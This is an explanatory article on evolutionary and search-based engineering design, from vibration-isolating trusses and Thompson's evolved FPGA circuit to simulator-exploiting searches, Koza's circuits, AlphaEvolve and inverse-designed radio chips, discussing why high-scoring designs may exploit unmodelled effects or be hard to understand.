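These figures compare the two ends of the same structure, so they don't measure its advantage over a regular truss, which may also reduce some vibration. The group tested a regular structure each time, and the University of Southampton says measurements on the flat truss and its regular counterpart confirmed the predicted improvement.

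A later design shows how the method can fail. Forrester and Keane folded a triangular truss so that each bay extended into the one before. They wanted to protect a plate on top from vibration at the base between 150 and 250 Hz. Rods easily collide in such a structure, and only 0.8% of random three-bay designs could be built. When the genetic algorithm produced a design with colliding rods, a gradient method moved the joints to separate the rods.

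The best three-bay design had a predicted isolation of 26 dB. On a shaking table, it achieved this over much of the band, but a strong resonance at 226 Hz reduced the average to only 0.7 dB. Forrester and Keane also give a figure of 2.4 dB when comparing it with the regular structure, but their wording leaves unclear whether this is the regular structure's isolation or the new design's improvement over it.

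One resonance can do this because the largest value dominates the average. Suppose a structure is tested at 21 frequencies. At 20 of them, it lets through 1/400 of the energy, which is 26 dB of isolation. At the last, resonance multiplies the energy by 18. The average energy ratio is then about 0.86, or roughly 0.7 dB of isolation.

Forrester and Keane do not say why the prediction missed the resonance. A lightly damped structure has sharp resonances, so a small error in the model or the construction can move one into the band or make it much stronger. Damping material would weaken such a resonance, but the purpose of the design was to avoid using it.

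According to the University of Southampton's account, the boom's irregular three-dimensional designs add no weight but would clearly be harder to build and deploy in space than conventional ones.

### Three springs under an optical table

At Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, Ponslet and Eldred experimented with a much simpler object, a table for optical equipment. The table weighed about 370 kg and rested on three identical steel springs. The springs stood on an aluminium block of about 1,850 kg, which served as the floor. A shaker pushed the block up and down 50 times a second near one corner. They wanted to find the spring positions that would minimise vertical motion at a point near another corner of the table.

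The springs had to go in holes on a six-by-eight grid, excluding the four corners. The arrangement also had to keep the table stable, with each spring compressed but not too far. Only 12.7% of random arrangements met all these conditions.

For the baseline, Ponslet and Eldred placed the springs almost symmetrically around the table's centre of mass, as an engineer would probably do without further analysis. In the model, the critical point moved at 21.2 millionths of an inch per second for each pound of force from the shaker. Random arrangements that met the conditions averaged 21.1, so the conventional design was no better than average for this purpose, though it suits a table whose future use is unknown.

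The genetic algorithm stored each arrangement as six whole numbers, a row and a column for each spring. One run used 10 designs over 15 generations and evaluated about 105 different arrangements. Ponslet and Eldred selected nine of the best designs from several sets of runs. The predicted motion for these nine was between 0.30 and 0.67 on the same scale, or 32 to 70 times less than the baseline.

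They also tried a gradient method, which ignored the grid and treated the springs' positions as continuous. It found an arrangement with a predicted motion of 0.20, but the springs then had to move to the nearest holes. Of the 64 ways to do this, 52 broke at least one condition, and the best of the remaining 12 gave a motion of 3.67.

There are 44 available holes and the springs are interchangeable, so only 44 × 43 × 42 / 6 = 13,244 arrangements exist. A computer could check them all and prove which was best, so the problem did not strictly need a sophisticated search.

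Ponslet and Eldred explained why the designs worked. The vibrating floor makes the table bounce and tilt at the same time. With the springs in the right places, the tilt lowers the critical point as the bounce raises it, and the two motions almost cancel, an effect called an anti-resonance. Each design the search found has an anti-resonance close to 50 Hz. When Ponslet and Eldred fixed two of the springs and moved the third, they found a curve of positions that would produce one near that frequency. This explains why the nine arrangements look so different but perform about equally well. Vibration was also much lower than in the baseline over a broad range of frequencies around 50 Hz, although the designs were scored only at 50 Hz.

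In the laboratory, the nine designs performed 7 to 46 times better than the baseline. This improvement was smaller than predicted, for at least two likely reasons. The remaining motion was so small that the team had trouble measuring it above the background noise, even after averaging about 200 samples. A near-perfect cancellation is also sensitive to small errors.

Suppose the bounce contributes 20 units of motion and the tilt takes away 19.7, which leaves 0.3. If the bounce is 5% stronger than expected, it contributes 21 units, and 1.3 remain. This 5% error more than quadruples the remaining motion and reduces the improvement over the baseline from about 70 times to 16. Ponslet and Eldred therefore simulated errors of up to 5% in the stiffness of each spring and plotted the resulting range of performance beside the measurements for each design.

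## Circuits that exploit physical effects nobody modelled

The spring arrangements at Sandia worked less well on the real table than in the model used to score them. A physical effect that a simulator leaves out can't help any candidate during the search. Once the winning design is built, the effect is more likely to harm its performance than improve it, because the search tuned the design to work without that effect.

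Scoring candidates on real hardware removes this restriction. The engineer builds each candidate and measures its performance, so heat, stray voltages, signals in the air and anything else that acts on it during the test can raise its score. A candidate that benefits from such an effect leaves more offspring, whether or not anyone knows the effect exists. An effect is unmodelled if it influences a design's performance but is missing from the designers' account of that performance.

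Few engineers can build every candidate design. NASA's antenna group would have had to bend and solder thousands of wires. But some electronic chips can be reconfigured into a new circuit in a fraction of a second, and in the 1990s researchers at the University of Sussex began to evolve circuits directly on them.

### A chip with no clock

Adrian Thompson described the best-known of these experiments in the 1996 conference paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry a computer can rearrange by writing new values to its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could pass signals straight across or perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours, such as giving a high output only when two inputs were both high. All the internal connections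 ran one way, so the search could test any arrangement without damaging the chip.

Thompson used only a ten-by-ten corner of the cells. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set what each cell did and where its signals went. The number of possible strings has 542 digits.

The circuit had to tell apart two input tones, voltages that cycled between high and low 1,000 or 10,000 times a second (1 kHz or 10 kHz). Ideally, its output would stay at 5 volts during one tone and 0 volts during the other.

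A circuit with a clock could easily tell the two tones apart. The slower tone stays high for 500 microseconds and the faster one for 50, so the circuit could count the ticks of a one-microsecond clock while the tone is high and check whether the count reached, say, 200. Thompson provided no clock and no external timing components. Each cell passes a signal on in less than 5 billionths of a second, so even a signal that went through all 100 cells in turn would arrive within half a microsecond. The circuit had to measure intervals at least 100 times as long. According to Thompson, many people thought this was impossible.

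The cells consist of transistors, which amplify voltages and take a moment to settle at high or low. In a conventional design, a clock makes each cell wait until its inputs have settled, so engineers can ignore the voltages in between. Without a clock, and with signals free to loop back to earlier cells, these intermediate voltages can affect the result. The search could therefore use behaviour that the rules of digital design exclude.

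### The score and the run

For each candidate, the computer loaded the string onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. A separate circuit added up the output voltage during each tone. Apart from its scale and two calibration constants, the fitness function was

score = |V₁ − V₁₀|

where V₁ is the average output during the 1 kHz tones and V₁₀ the average during the 10 kHz tones. A perfect circuit scores 5. One that merely copies its input is high half the time for both tones, so its averages are both 2.5 volts and it scores 0. Thompson needed the calibration constants because slight differences in how the equipment measured the two tones gave these copying circuits a small positive score, and the search got stuck on them.

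The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, so the output can be high for either tone. Thompson allowed either because a problem with more solutions is easier to solve. The search also needs a score that rises with small improvements. It had failed in earlier experiments, where he checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1.

The genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 strings, copied the best one unchanged into the next generation, and made an average of 2.7 mutations to each new string. Thompson watched the output of the best circuit on an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage against time.

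| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the tone, with a fast ripple | Copy of the tone, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Copy of the tone |
| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 V | Copy of the tone |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Steady 0 V | High, with rapid glitches |
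| 3,500 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

By generation 1,100, the best circuit's output averaged about 5 volts for one tone and 2.5 volts for the other, a score of 2.5 out of 5 by the simplified formula. Later circuits behaved irregularly but separated the tones better. Thompson writes that the output at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Between then and generation 2,800, the output also switched from being high for the slow tone to being high for the fast one.

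The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and nothing visible changed in the next thousand. Each test took about five seconds, so testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations took about two weeks.

### Which cells mattered

Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, then removed the cells and wires that were not on any of these routes. This left about half of them.

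Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured the score for longer than during the search. It released the cell if the score fell and left it fixed otherwise, then tried another. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the program to detect individually, but fixing all of them together clearly spoiled the circuit's performance. To test these cells, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

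In the end, 32 cells had to stay active. Some had no connected path to the output, so the circuit diagram already left them out. Holding one of these constant, in the top left corner, caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Holding another constant, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no neighbouring cell used the result it computed.

These tests show that the unconnected cells affected the circuit, but not how. Thompson suggested that they might have acted through the shared power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire induces a voltage in another nearby. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and designs, presents electromagnetic coupling as an established fact, although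 Thompson offered it only as a possibility.

It was also uncertain how the circuit measured time. Bird and Layzell say in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that it relied on a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between parts of a chip.

### Other temperatures and other silicon

During the search, the chip's case was at 31 degrees Celsius, give or take 5. At 31.2 degrees, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for tones above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for tones below about 1.6 kHz. For tones in between, the output flickered between 0 and 5 volts, but both test tones lay well outside that range.

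Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 degrees by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Temperature changes the speed and resistance of transistors, so heating or cooling the chip moved the uncertain range up or down in frequency. For a small fraction of the time, the hot chip's output dropped to 0 volts during the fast tone, and the cold chip's output jumped to 5 volts during the slow tone.

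Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved, and made occasional errors well outside that range. Lehman and colleagues make it sound more fragile than it was when they write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different ten-by-ten area of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After another 100 generations, the search had restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original area, its best circuit also got worse, but another member worked perfectly.

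The loss of 7% did not come from moving the circuit to a new chip, as is sometimes assumed. In 1996, Thompson had only speculated about how the circuit would perform on another chip. He later tried it on one of the same model, and it performed worse. No two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances, so a circuit that depends on these details may not work as well on another chip. Thompson went on to study how to evolve more robust circuits.

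Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. He had no human-made circuit built from the same cells under the same restrictions to compare it with, so it is unclear whether the circuit was better than a human design.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly alternating voltage without any input. The target was 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz). Engineers usually use the time a capacitor takes to discharge through a resistor to set an oscillator's frequency, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to avoid them.

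He built a circuit board with a grid of electronically controlled switches that could connect ten transistors in many different ways. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even if it was just noise. In Bird and Layzell's account, the fitness function was

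score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, f is the average measured frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and f_target is 25 kHz. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target. If the average frequency was 60 Hz or less, the score equalled a.

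Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when the researchers checked them with an oscilloscope. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, compared with at least 100 for the successful oscillators, and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly.

Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. They were connected to an open switch with such high resistance that even a very weak signal could produce a measurable voltage. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output rose when someone brought a hand close and fell if that person was earthed, which confirmed that the inputs were this sensitive. The researchers describe no test with the computers switched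 off, so the source of the signals is a plausible inference.

The formula measured the signal at the output without checking where it came from. Layzell had anticipated that circuits might pick up hum from the electrical mains, which alternate 50 times a second in Britain. The limit of 60 kept circuits from earning a frequency reward for that hum, but any faster signal from outside still counted.

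Two other features of the score made the gap easier to exploit. The reward for strength favoured circuits that amplified anything at all, which was a step towards a radio receiver as well as an oscillator. The test also took only 20 samples, 0.1 milliseconds apart, so a radio signal had to stay reasonably steady for just two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measured frequency of such a signal varies between 20 and 25 kHz and averages 22.5. The fraction is 20/25 = 0.8 and the last bracket is 25 − 2.5 = 22.5, so their product is 18. A perfect oscillator would get 25, so the circuit gets 72% of the reward for frequency without generating any oscillation. A longer test would have exposed the fluctuations, but a circuit that picked up a steady broadcast could still have passed that test. Shielding the board from radio waves would have removed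 the signal.

Even the real oscillators used unexpected parts of their surroundings. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the same order as before. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits depended on a starting condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only when the switches closed in that order. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

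In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. The oscilloscope had been providing a path to 0 volts. He tested this explanation by simulating a circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the circuit worked.

### Searches that exploited faults in a simulator

A search run in a simulator can't exploit real physical effects that the simulator leaves out, but it can exploit effects that exist only in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe several searches that did. They selected their examples from 90 stories that researchers submitted, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

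In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the aircraft smoothly, with little force on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

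The cause was arithmetic overflow. Computers often store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so a number that is too large can roll over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. Some programs braked so hard that the calculated force exceeded the largest number the simulator could store. The simulator sometimes recorded this force as zero and gave a perfect score to a program that would have been disastrous on a real aircraft carrier.

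Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved simulated soft robots made of small cells and scored them by how well they moved. The simulator advanced time in steps, updating the robot's position at each one. To save computing time, it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small robots were easier to simulate accurately.

The search produced robots with only a few cells, which made the simulator's time steps long. A cell falling at one metre a second moves a millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second, but a centimetre in a step ten times as long. The lowest cells could therefore end up below the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, which gave the robots energy with no physical source. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. To fix this, the researchers set a larger minimum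 size, changed the rule for step length and increased the damping where robots touched the ground.

Both faults helped designs in the same way as the stray effects on Thompson's chip. Random variation produced a candidate that benefited, and selection kept it. But Thompson's circuit used physical effects and separated the tones on a real chip, while Feldt's programs relied on an overflow that existed only in his simulator, so they worked nowhere else.

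The two faults also needed different repairs. The brake simulator would compute one quantity wrongly for any program that braked hard enough. Cheney's simulator approximated the physics well enough for most robots, but varying the robot's size during the search could make the approximation worse.

### Koza's circuits

John Koza used genetic programming to evolve circuits in a simulator, and many of the results look familiar to engineers. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results from many fields, by his own group and others, that he considers competitive with human work. Several are circuits that do the same job as patented ones.

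The evolving program can be a set of instructions that builds a circuit by starting from something very simple and adding or connecting components, much as the tree of commands built the NASA antenna. Koza notes that many of the successful searches used such a process with engineers' usual building blocks, which for circuits are parts such as resistors, capacitors and transistors.

A 1996 search rediscovered the ladder filter, which George Campbell had patented in 1917. One version lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The signal travels through a row of coils, and after each coil a capacitor connects the path to 0 volts. The coils obstruct high frequencies more than low ones, while the capacitors let high frequencies through more easily and so drain them away.

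Well above the frequency where the filter begins to block signals, raising the frequency tenfold makes each coil obstruct the signal about ten times as much and each capacitor drain it about ten times as easily. Each stage of the ladder then passes about a hundredth as much voltage as before, and three stages together pass about a millionth. An engineer can see why the evolved filter works from the diagram and this calculation. No such calculation explains Thompson's circuit, because some cells it needs have no connection to the output in the diagram.

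Other searches rediscovered filters that Otto Zobel and Wilhelm Cauer had patented in the 1920s and 1930s, and part of an amplifier that Sidney Darlington had patented in 1953. Matching old patents shows that a search can reach designs that were once inventive, which is a lower standard than beating a current engineer. *Human-Competitive Evolvable Hardware Created by Means of Genetic Programming* covers six newer circuits, whose patents were issued in 2000 and 2001.

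Koza reports that most results that duplicated the function of a patented invention did so in a new way that did not infringe the patent. In an earlier count by his group, from 2003, 11 results infringed a patent and 10 did not. The searches therefore produced both standard and unfamiliar designs.

The contrast with Thompson's circuit is probably due largely to Koza's simulator, which included no stray coupling between components and no neighbouring computers, so no candidate could benefit from them. The encoding also differed. Koza's searches assembled ordinary components with well-understood equations, while Thompson's rearranged cells designed for digital logic and left out the clock that normally makes them behave digitally. A search on real hardware that allowed only conventional, clocked circuits would have had fewer unusual physical effects to exploit.

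### Three explanations for a strange design with a good score

An unusual design with a high score may be an unfamiliar solution to the problem the engineers intended. Examples include NASA's bent-wire antenna and Koza's circuits that match a patent's function in a new way. These designs work through known physics that the simulator included, even if nobody would have thought of the shape or the arrangement.

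A design may instead solve the intended problem through a physical effect that nobody modelled, as Thompson's circuit did. Such a design works where it evolved, but the known theory of its parts doesn't explain how, so engineers can't use that theory to predict where else it will work.

A design may also solve a different problem that happens to score well. Feldt's programs made the recorded force zero instead of keeping the real force low. This can happen without a faulty simulator or any unknown physics. Lehman and colleagues describe an optical system, found by search, that scored twice as well as the designs from an earlier study. It met every stated requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

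These explanations can overlap, because whether a design does the job and whether it uses an unmodelled effect are separate matters.

| Design | Does it do the intended job? | Does it rely on an effect missing from the designers' account? |
|---|---|---|
| Bent-wire antenna | Yes | No |
| Thompson's tone circuit | Yes, where it evolved | Yes, a physical one |
| Circuits that amplified radio signals | No | Yes, a physical one |
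| Aircraft brake programs | No | Yes, a fault in the simulator |
| Optical system with the 20-metre lens | No | No |

All five designs scored well, so the score alone can't separate these cases. Feldt became suspicious because perfect programs appeared too soon. Layzell saw on an oscilloscope that some of his best circuits were not oscillating properly. Anyone who read the lens's dimensions could tell it was useless.

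The classification also depends on what the engineers wanted. Thompson's fitness function rewarded circuits for separating two tones on one corner of one chip, at the temperature of his laboratory, and the evolved circuit did that. A manufacturer would want a circuit that worked on every chip of that model, and by that standard the same circuit solved the wrong problem.

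## Whether engineers can understand a design after it is found

A manufacturer who wanted to put Thompson's tone circuit on every chip would need to know more about it than its score. Engineers can understand a design in at least three ways, each with its own test.

- They can simulate it, which means calculating what it will do under given conditions. To test this, they pick conditions that the search never tried and compare the calculation with a measurement.
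- They can know which parts matter. To test this, they remove or freeze a part and see whether performance drops.
- They can have a principle that yields new designs. To test this, they change the requirements and write down a good design without running another search.

An engineer may have one kind of understanding without the others. NASA's antenna group could simulate its bent-wire antenna but gave no principle that explained the bends. Thompson knew which cells his circuit needed, but the known theory of those cells did not predict what they would do together. The map of low-delta-V orbits provides a principle for only part of the problem, because it leaves out coverage.

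### Design rules from a Pareto front

One winning design gives an engineer little to generalise from. Deb and Srinivasan (2006), in *Innovization*, recommend studying a whole Pareto front instead. Every design on the front is the best available for some compromise between the objectives, so anything they all have in common is probably part of what makes them good. The name combines "innovation" and "optimization". The procedure has five main steps:

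1. Optimise for each objective alone, to find the two ends of the front.
2. Run NSGA-II on both objectives together, to fill in the designs between.
3. Pick up to ten well-spread designs and improve them with a local search.
4. Check several points on the front with a different optimisation method.
5. Look for relations among the variables, scores and limits that hold for all the designs, or for a whole stretch of the front.

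Deb and Srinivasan did the last step mostly by plotting the results and looking at them. Later researchers have automated part of it.

One of their examples is a coil spring that has to carry loads of up to 1,000 pounds. The objectives were to use as little metal as possible and to keep the stress in the metal low. The search could choose the wire diameter d from 42 available sizes, the diameter D of the coil, and the number of turns N. The stiffness of such a spring, in pounds of force per inch of compression, is

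k = G × d⁴ / (8 × N × D³)

where G measures how strongly the metal resists twisting, here 11.5 million pounds per square inch (psi). The table shows the two ends of the front and one spring in between.

| Spring | d (inches) | D (inches) | N | Volume (cubic inches) | Stress (psi) | k (pounds per inch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least metal | 0.283 | 1.223 | 9 | 2.66 | 188,000 | 560 |
| In between | 0.394 | 1.779 | 11 | 8.86 | 100,000 | 559 |
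| Least stress | 0.500 | 1.969 | 21 | 27.94 | 56,600 | 560 |

The largest spring uses more than ten times as much metal as the smallest, but all three are equally stiff. (The 559 comes from rounding.) Deb and Srinivasan found the same stiffness all along the Pareto front.

They traced the number to one of the requirements. When the load rises from 300 to 1,000 pounds, the spring has to shorten by at least another 1.25 inches. The extra 700 pounds shorten it by 700/k inches, so k can be at most 700/1.25 = 560.

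Engineers can also work out why every optimal spring reaches that limit. For a given wire and number of turns, a narrower coil uses less metal and is under less stress, which improves both objectives. But it is also stiffer, because stiffness is inversely proportional to D³. The best spring therefore has the narrowest coil that the stiffness limit allows.

This principle held when Deb and Srinivasan changed the requirements. It predicts a stiffness of 280 if the spring has to shorten by 2.5 inches, and 1,120 if it has to shorten by 0.625 inches. They ran the search again for both cases and got springs with about those stiffnesses.

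An engineer could derive the stiffness rule from the equations without any search, as above, so their claim that such rules would be difficult to arrive at otherwise seems too strong in this case. The search did show where to look. Another of their findings would be much harder to guess. Only five of the 42 wire sizes appear on the front, and a single size, 0.331 inches, is best for every spring whose metal has a yield strength between 130,000 and 165,000 psi. A manufacturer could use this to keep a smaller stock of wire.

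Rules of this kind can also stop working partway along a front. Deb and Srinivasan give the example of a beam welded to a support, designed for low cost and little bending under load. Along most of the front, the cheaper designs keep the beam at its maximum depth of 10 inches but have a longer weld, and both the weld and the beam are thinner. Deb and Srinivasan could use this rule to make new designs, but they found the part about the weld hard to explain from the equations.

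At a cost of about 2.51 (in the paper's units), the beam reaches its buckling limit. To reduce the cost further, the engineer has to make the beam less deep and both the beam and the weld thicker. An engineer who kept applying the rule learned from the more expensive beams would get a beam that buckles.

### How AlphaEvolve evolves programs

The spring has only three variables, so its front is easy to plot. A computer program may have hundreds of lines, but engineers can at least read them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that evolves programs with the help of language models. It works like this:

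1. A person supplies a program that runs, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude.
2. AlphaEvolve selects a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with some others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit consists of a piece of the existing code and the code that should replace it.
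4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new program. It can start with easy tests, so that poor programs drop out before the expensive ones.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database has to keep the best programs without letting them all become alike. Its design draws on two established methods. One divides the population into islands that evolve separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as short or long.

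AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm that uses an evaluation function as its fitness function and a language model for mutation and crossover. In older genetic programming, engineers had to write the rules for varying a program by hand, and it was hard to build knowledge of the subject into those rules. A language model trained on a large amount of code can suggest changes that a programmer might try.

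The results depend on building on earlier improvements as well as on the language model. When the team gave the model the same starting program every time, so that no improvement could build on an earlier one, the system did worse on both problems they tried, averaged over three runs with the same computing budget. A version with only a small language model also did worse on the one problem where they tried it. The original results came from Gemini 2.0 models, so the same loop might do better with newer ones.

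### What AlphaEvolve improved on

Novikov and colleagues report these results, among others.

| Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | The rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Splitting up matrix multiplications to train Gemini | A rule written by experts | 23% average speed-up, and 1% less training time overall |
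| Computing attention, a central step in running a language model | Code that a compiler had already optimised | 32% speed-up |
| Arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | A highly optimised human design | Drops some unnecessary bits |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications |
| Fitting equal spheres around a central one so that all touch it, in 11 dimensions | 592 spheres | 593 spheres |

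The engineering baselines are strong because Google's engineers relied on that code and had good reason to improve it. For the matrix multiplications, the team ran the search on half of the matrix sizes that came up in practice and tested the result on the other half. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months. The circuit is a weaker example because the software that turns such designs into chips independently made the same saving at a later stage.

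In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, the baseline for 4 × 4 matrices. The new method takes 48, and the saving compounds because large matrices can use the method repeatedly. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns needs five rounds, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method takes about 10% fewer multiplications.

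People already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but these do not work on blocks, so they cannot be repeated in this way. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 multiplications for arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1. The new method multiplies complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Each complex multiplication generally takes at least three real multiplications, so the method may save nothing for real matrices.

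The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and found a better one in about 20%. Some of the improvements are tiny. In a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Other systems matched some of these records within months. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The paper did not run both systems with the same budget, so the comparison shows that other systems could reach the records but does not show that CodeEvolve searches better. With equal budgets, CodeEvolve beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems.

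*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites work that used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about how hard it is to approximate the shortest route through a set of cities. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

### How much readable code explains

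The rule for Google's data centres is short enough to examine in full. A machine can have plenty of free memory but no free processor cores, in which case the memory is stranded because no job can use it. When a job arrives, the rule scores every machine that has room for it, and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. If the job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the evolved score is

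score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Take a job that needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory, and three machines with invented capacities.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory (GB) | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| Y | 4 | 64 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| Z | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

The job goes to X. Machine Y comes last because of the sum m/c + c/m, which is 2 when c and m are equal and larger when they differ. After taking the job, Y would have 2 cores and 56 GB left, and much of that memory would probably go unused for lack of cores. An engineer can take from this the principle of putting each job where it uses up processor and memory in equal proportion.

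The other two terms are harder to explain. They favour machines with a lot of free capacity, so X scores higher than Z even though the job fits Z exactly and would leave nothing stranded there. A common packing rule instead fills the tightest space first. The formula doesn't show why favouring free capacity works better for Google. The search scored candidates on records of Google's jobs and machines, so this approach may work because of that mix of jobs, and it may not suit another company.

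Even so, engineers understand this rule far better than they would understand a neural network doing the same job. Novikov and colleagues chose the rule over a network trained by reinforcement learning. They say the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

Longer programs are less transparent. To find the 48-multiplication method, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods. That program starts with random numbers and uses gradients to adjust them step by step to reduce the error, so only the outer search is evolutionary. In 15 rounds of edits, the language model added random noise in several places, a penalty for numbers that are not multiples of one half, a limit on large values that loosens and tightens in cycles, and a step that replaces some numbers at random.

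Any programmer in the field can see what each of these changes does, but telling which ones the program needs is much harder. To find out, someone would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the search, much as Thompson froze the cells of his circuit.

The comments in the code are unreliable. Above the line that sets the size of the starting numbers, one comment says to use a smaller scale, and the next says to increase the scale slightly. The line multiplies the scale by 0.2. The comments were probably left over from different edits and explain those edits rather than the finished program.

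Anyone can easily check the multiplication method from this search by multiplying it out, but that doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough or show whether 47 would be. Mathematicians don't know the smallest number even for 3 × 3 matrices, where the best known method takes 23.

People who use AlphaEvolve also have to understand their own scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and ways of scoring that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They must have learned some things about their problems from wrong answers that scored well.

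### Wireless chips with random-looking layouts

Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and their colleagues at Princeton University have produced designs that are much harder to understand. A wireless chip contains ordinary circuits and metal structures that guide, split and combine radio waves. Karahan, Liu and colleagues write in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* that designing such chips can take years of expertise, with circuits designed by hand and metal structures based on templates. An engineer usually starts with a layout of parts with known functions, then adjusts their dimensions. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the group, describes this adjustment as time-consuming.

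*Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta of Princeton, does not use templates. It encodes an antenna as a surface divided into small cells, which can form almost any shape. If each cell of a 16-by-16 grid can be either metal or empty, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns, a 78-digit number.

Simulating the radio waves on even one pattern takes a lot of computing, so the group trained a neural network to predict the result much faster. James (2025) explains in the trade publication All About Circuits that an optimiser such as a genetic algorithm then starts from a random pattern and uses the network to score its changes. The search can be evolutionary, but the network makes it practical. Wireless Design Online (2025) reports that work which used to take skilled engineers weeks now takes hours.

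A learned simulator is only an approximation, so a search over so many patterns may settle on one whose performance the network overestimates. Feldt's brake programs scored well for a similar reason. Designers can catch such an error by running the winning pattern through a full simulation before they make the chip.

In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says of the patterns, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He compared the layout of one amplifier to a QR code, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*.

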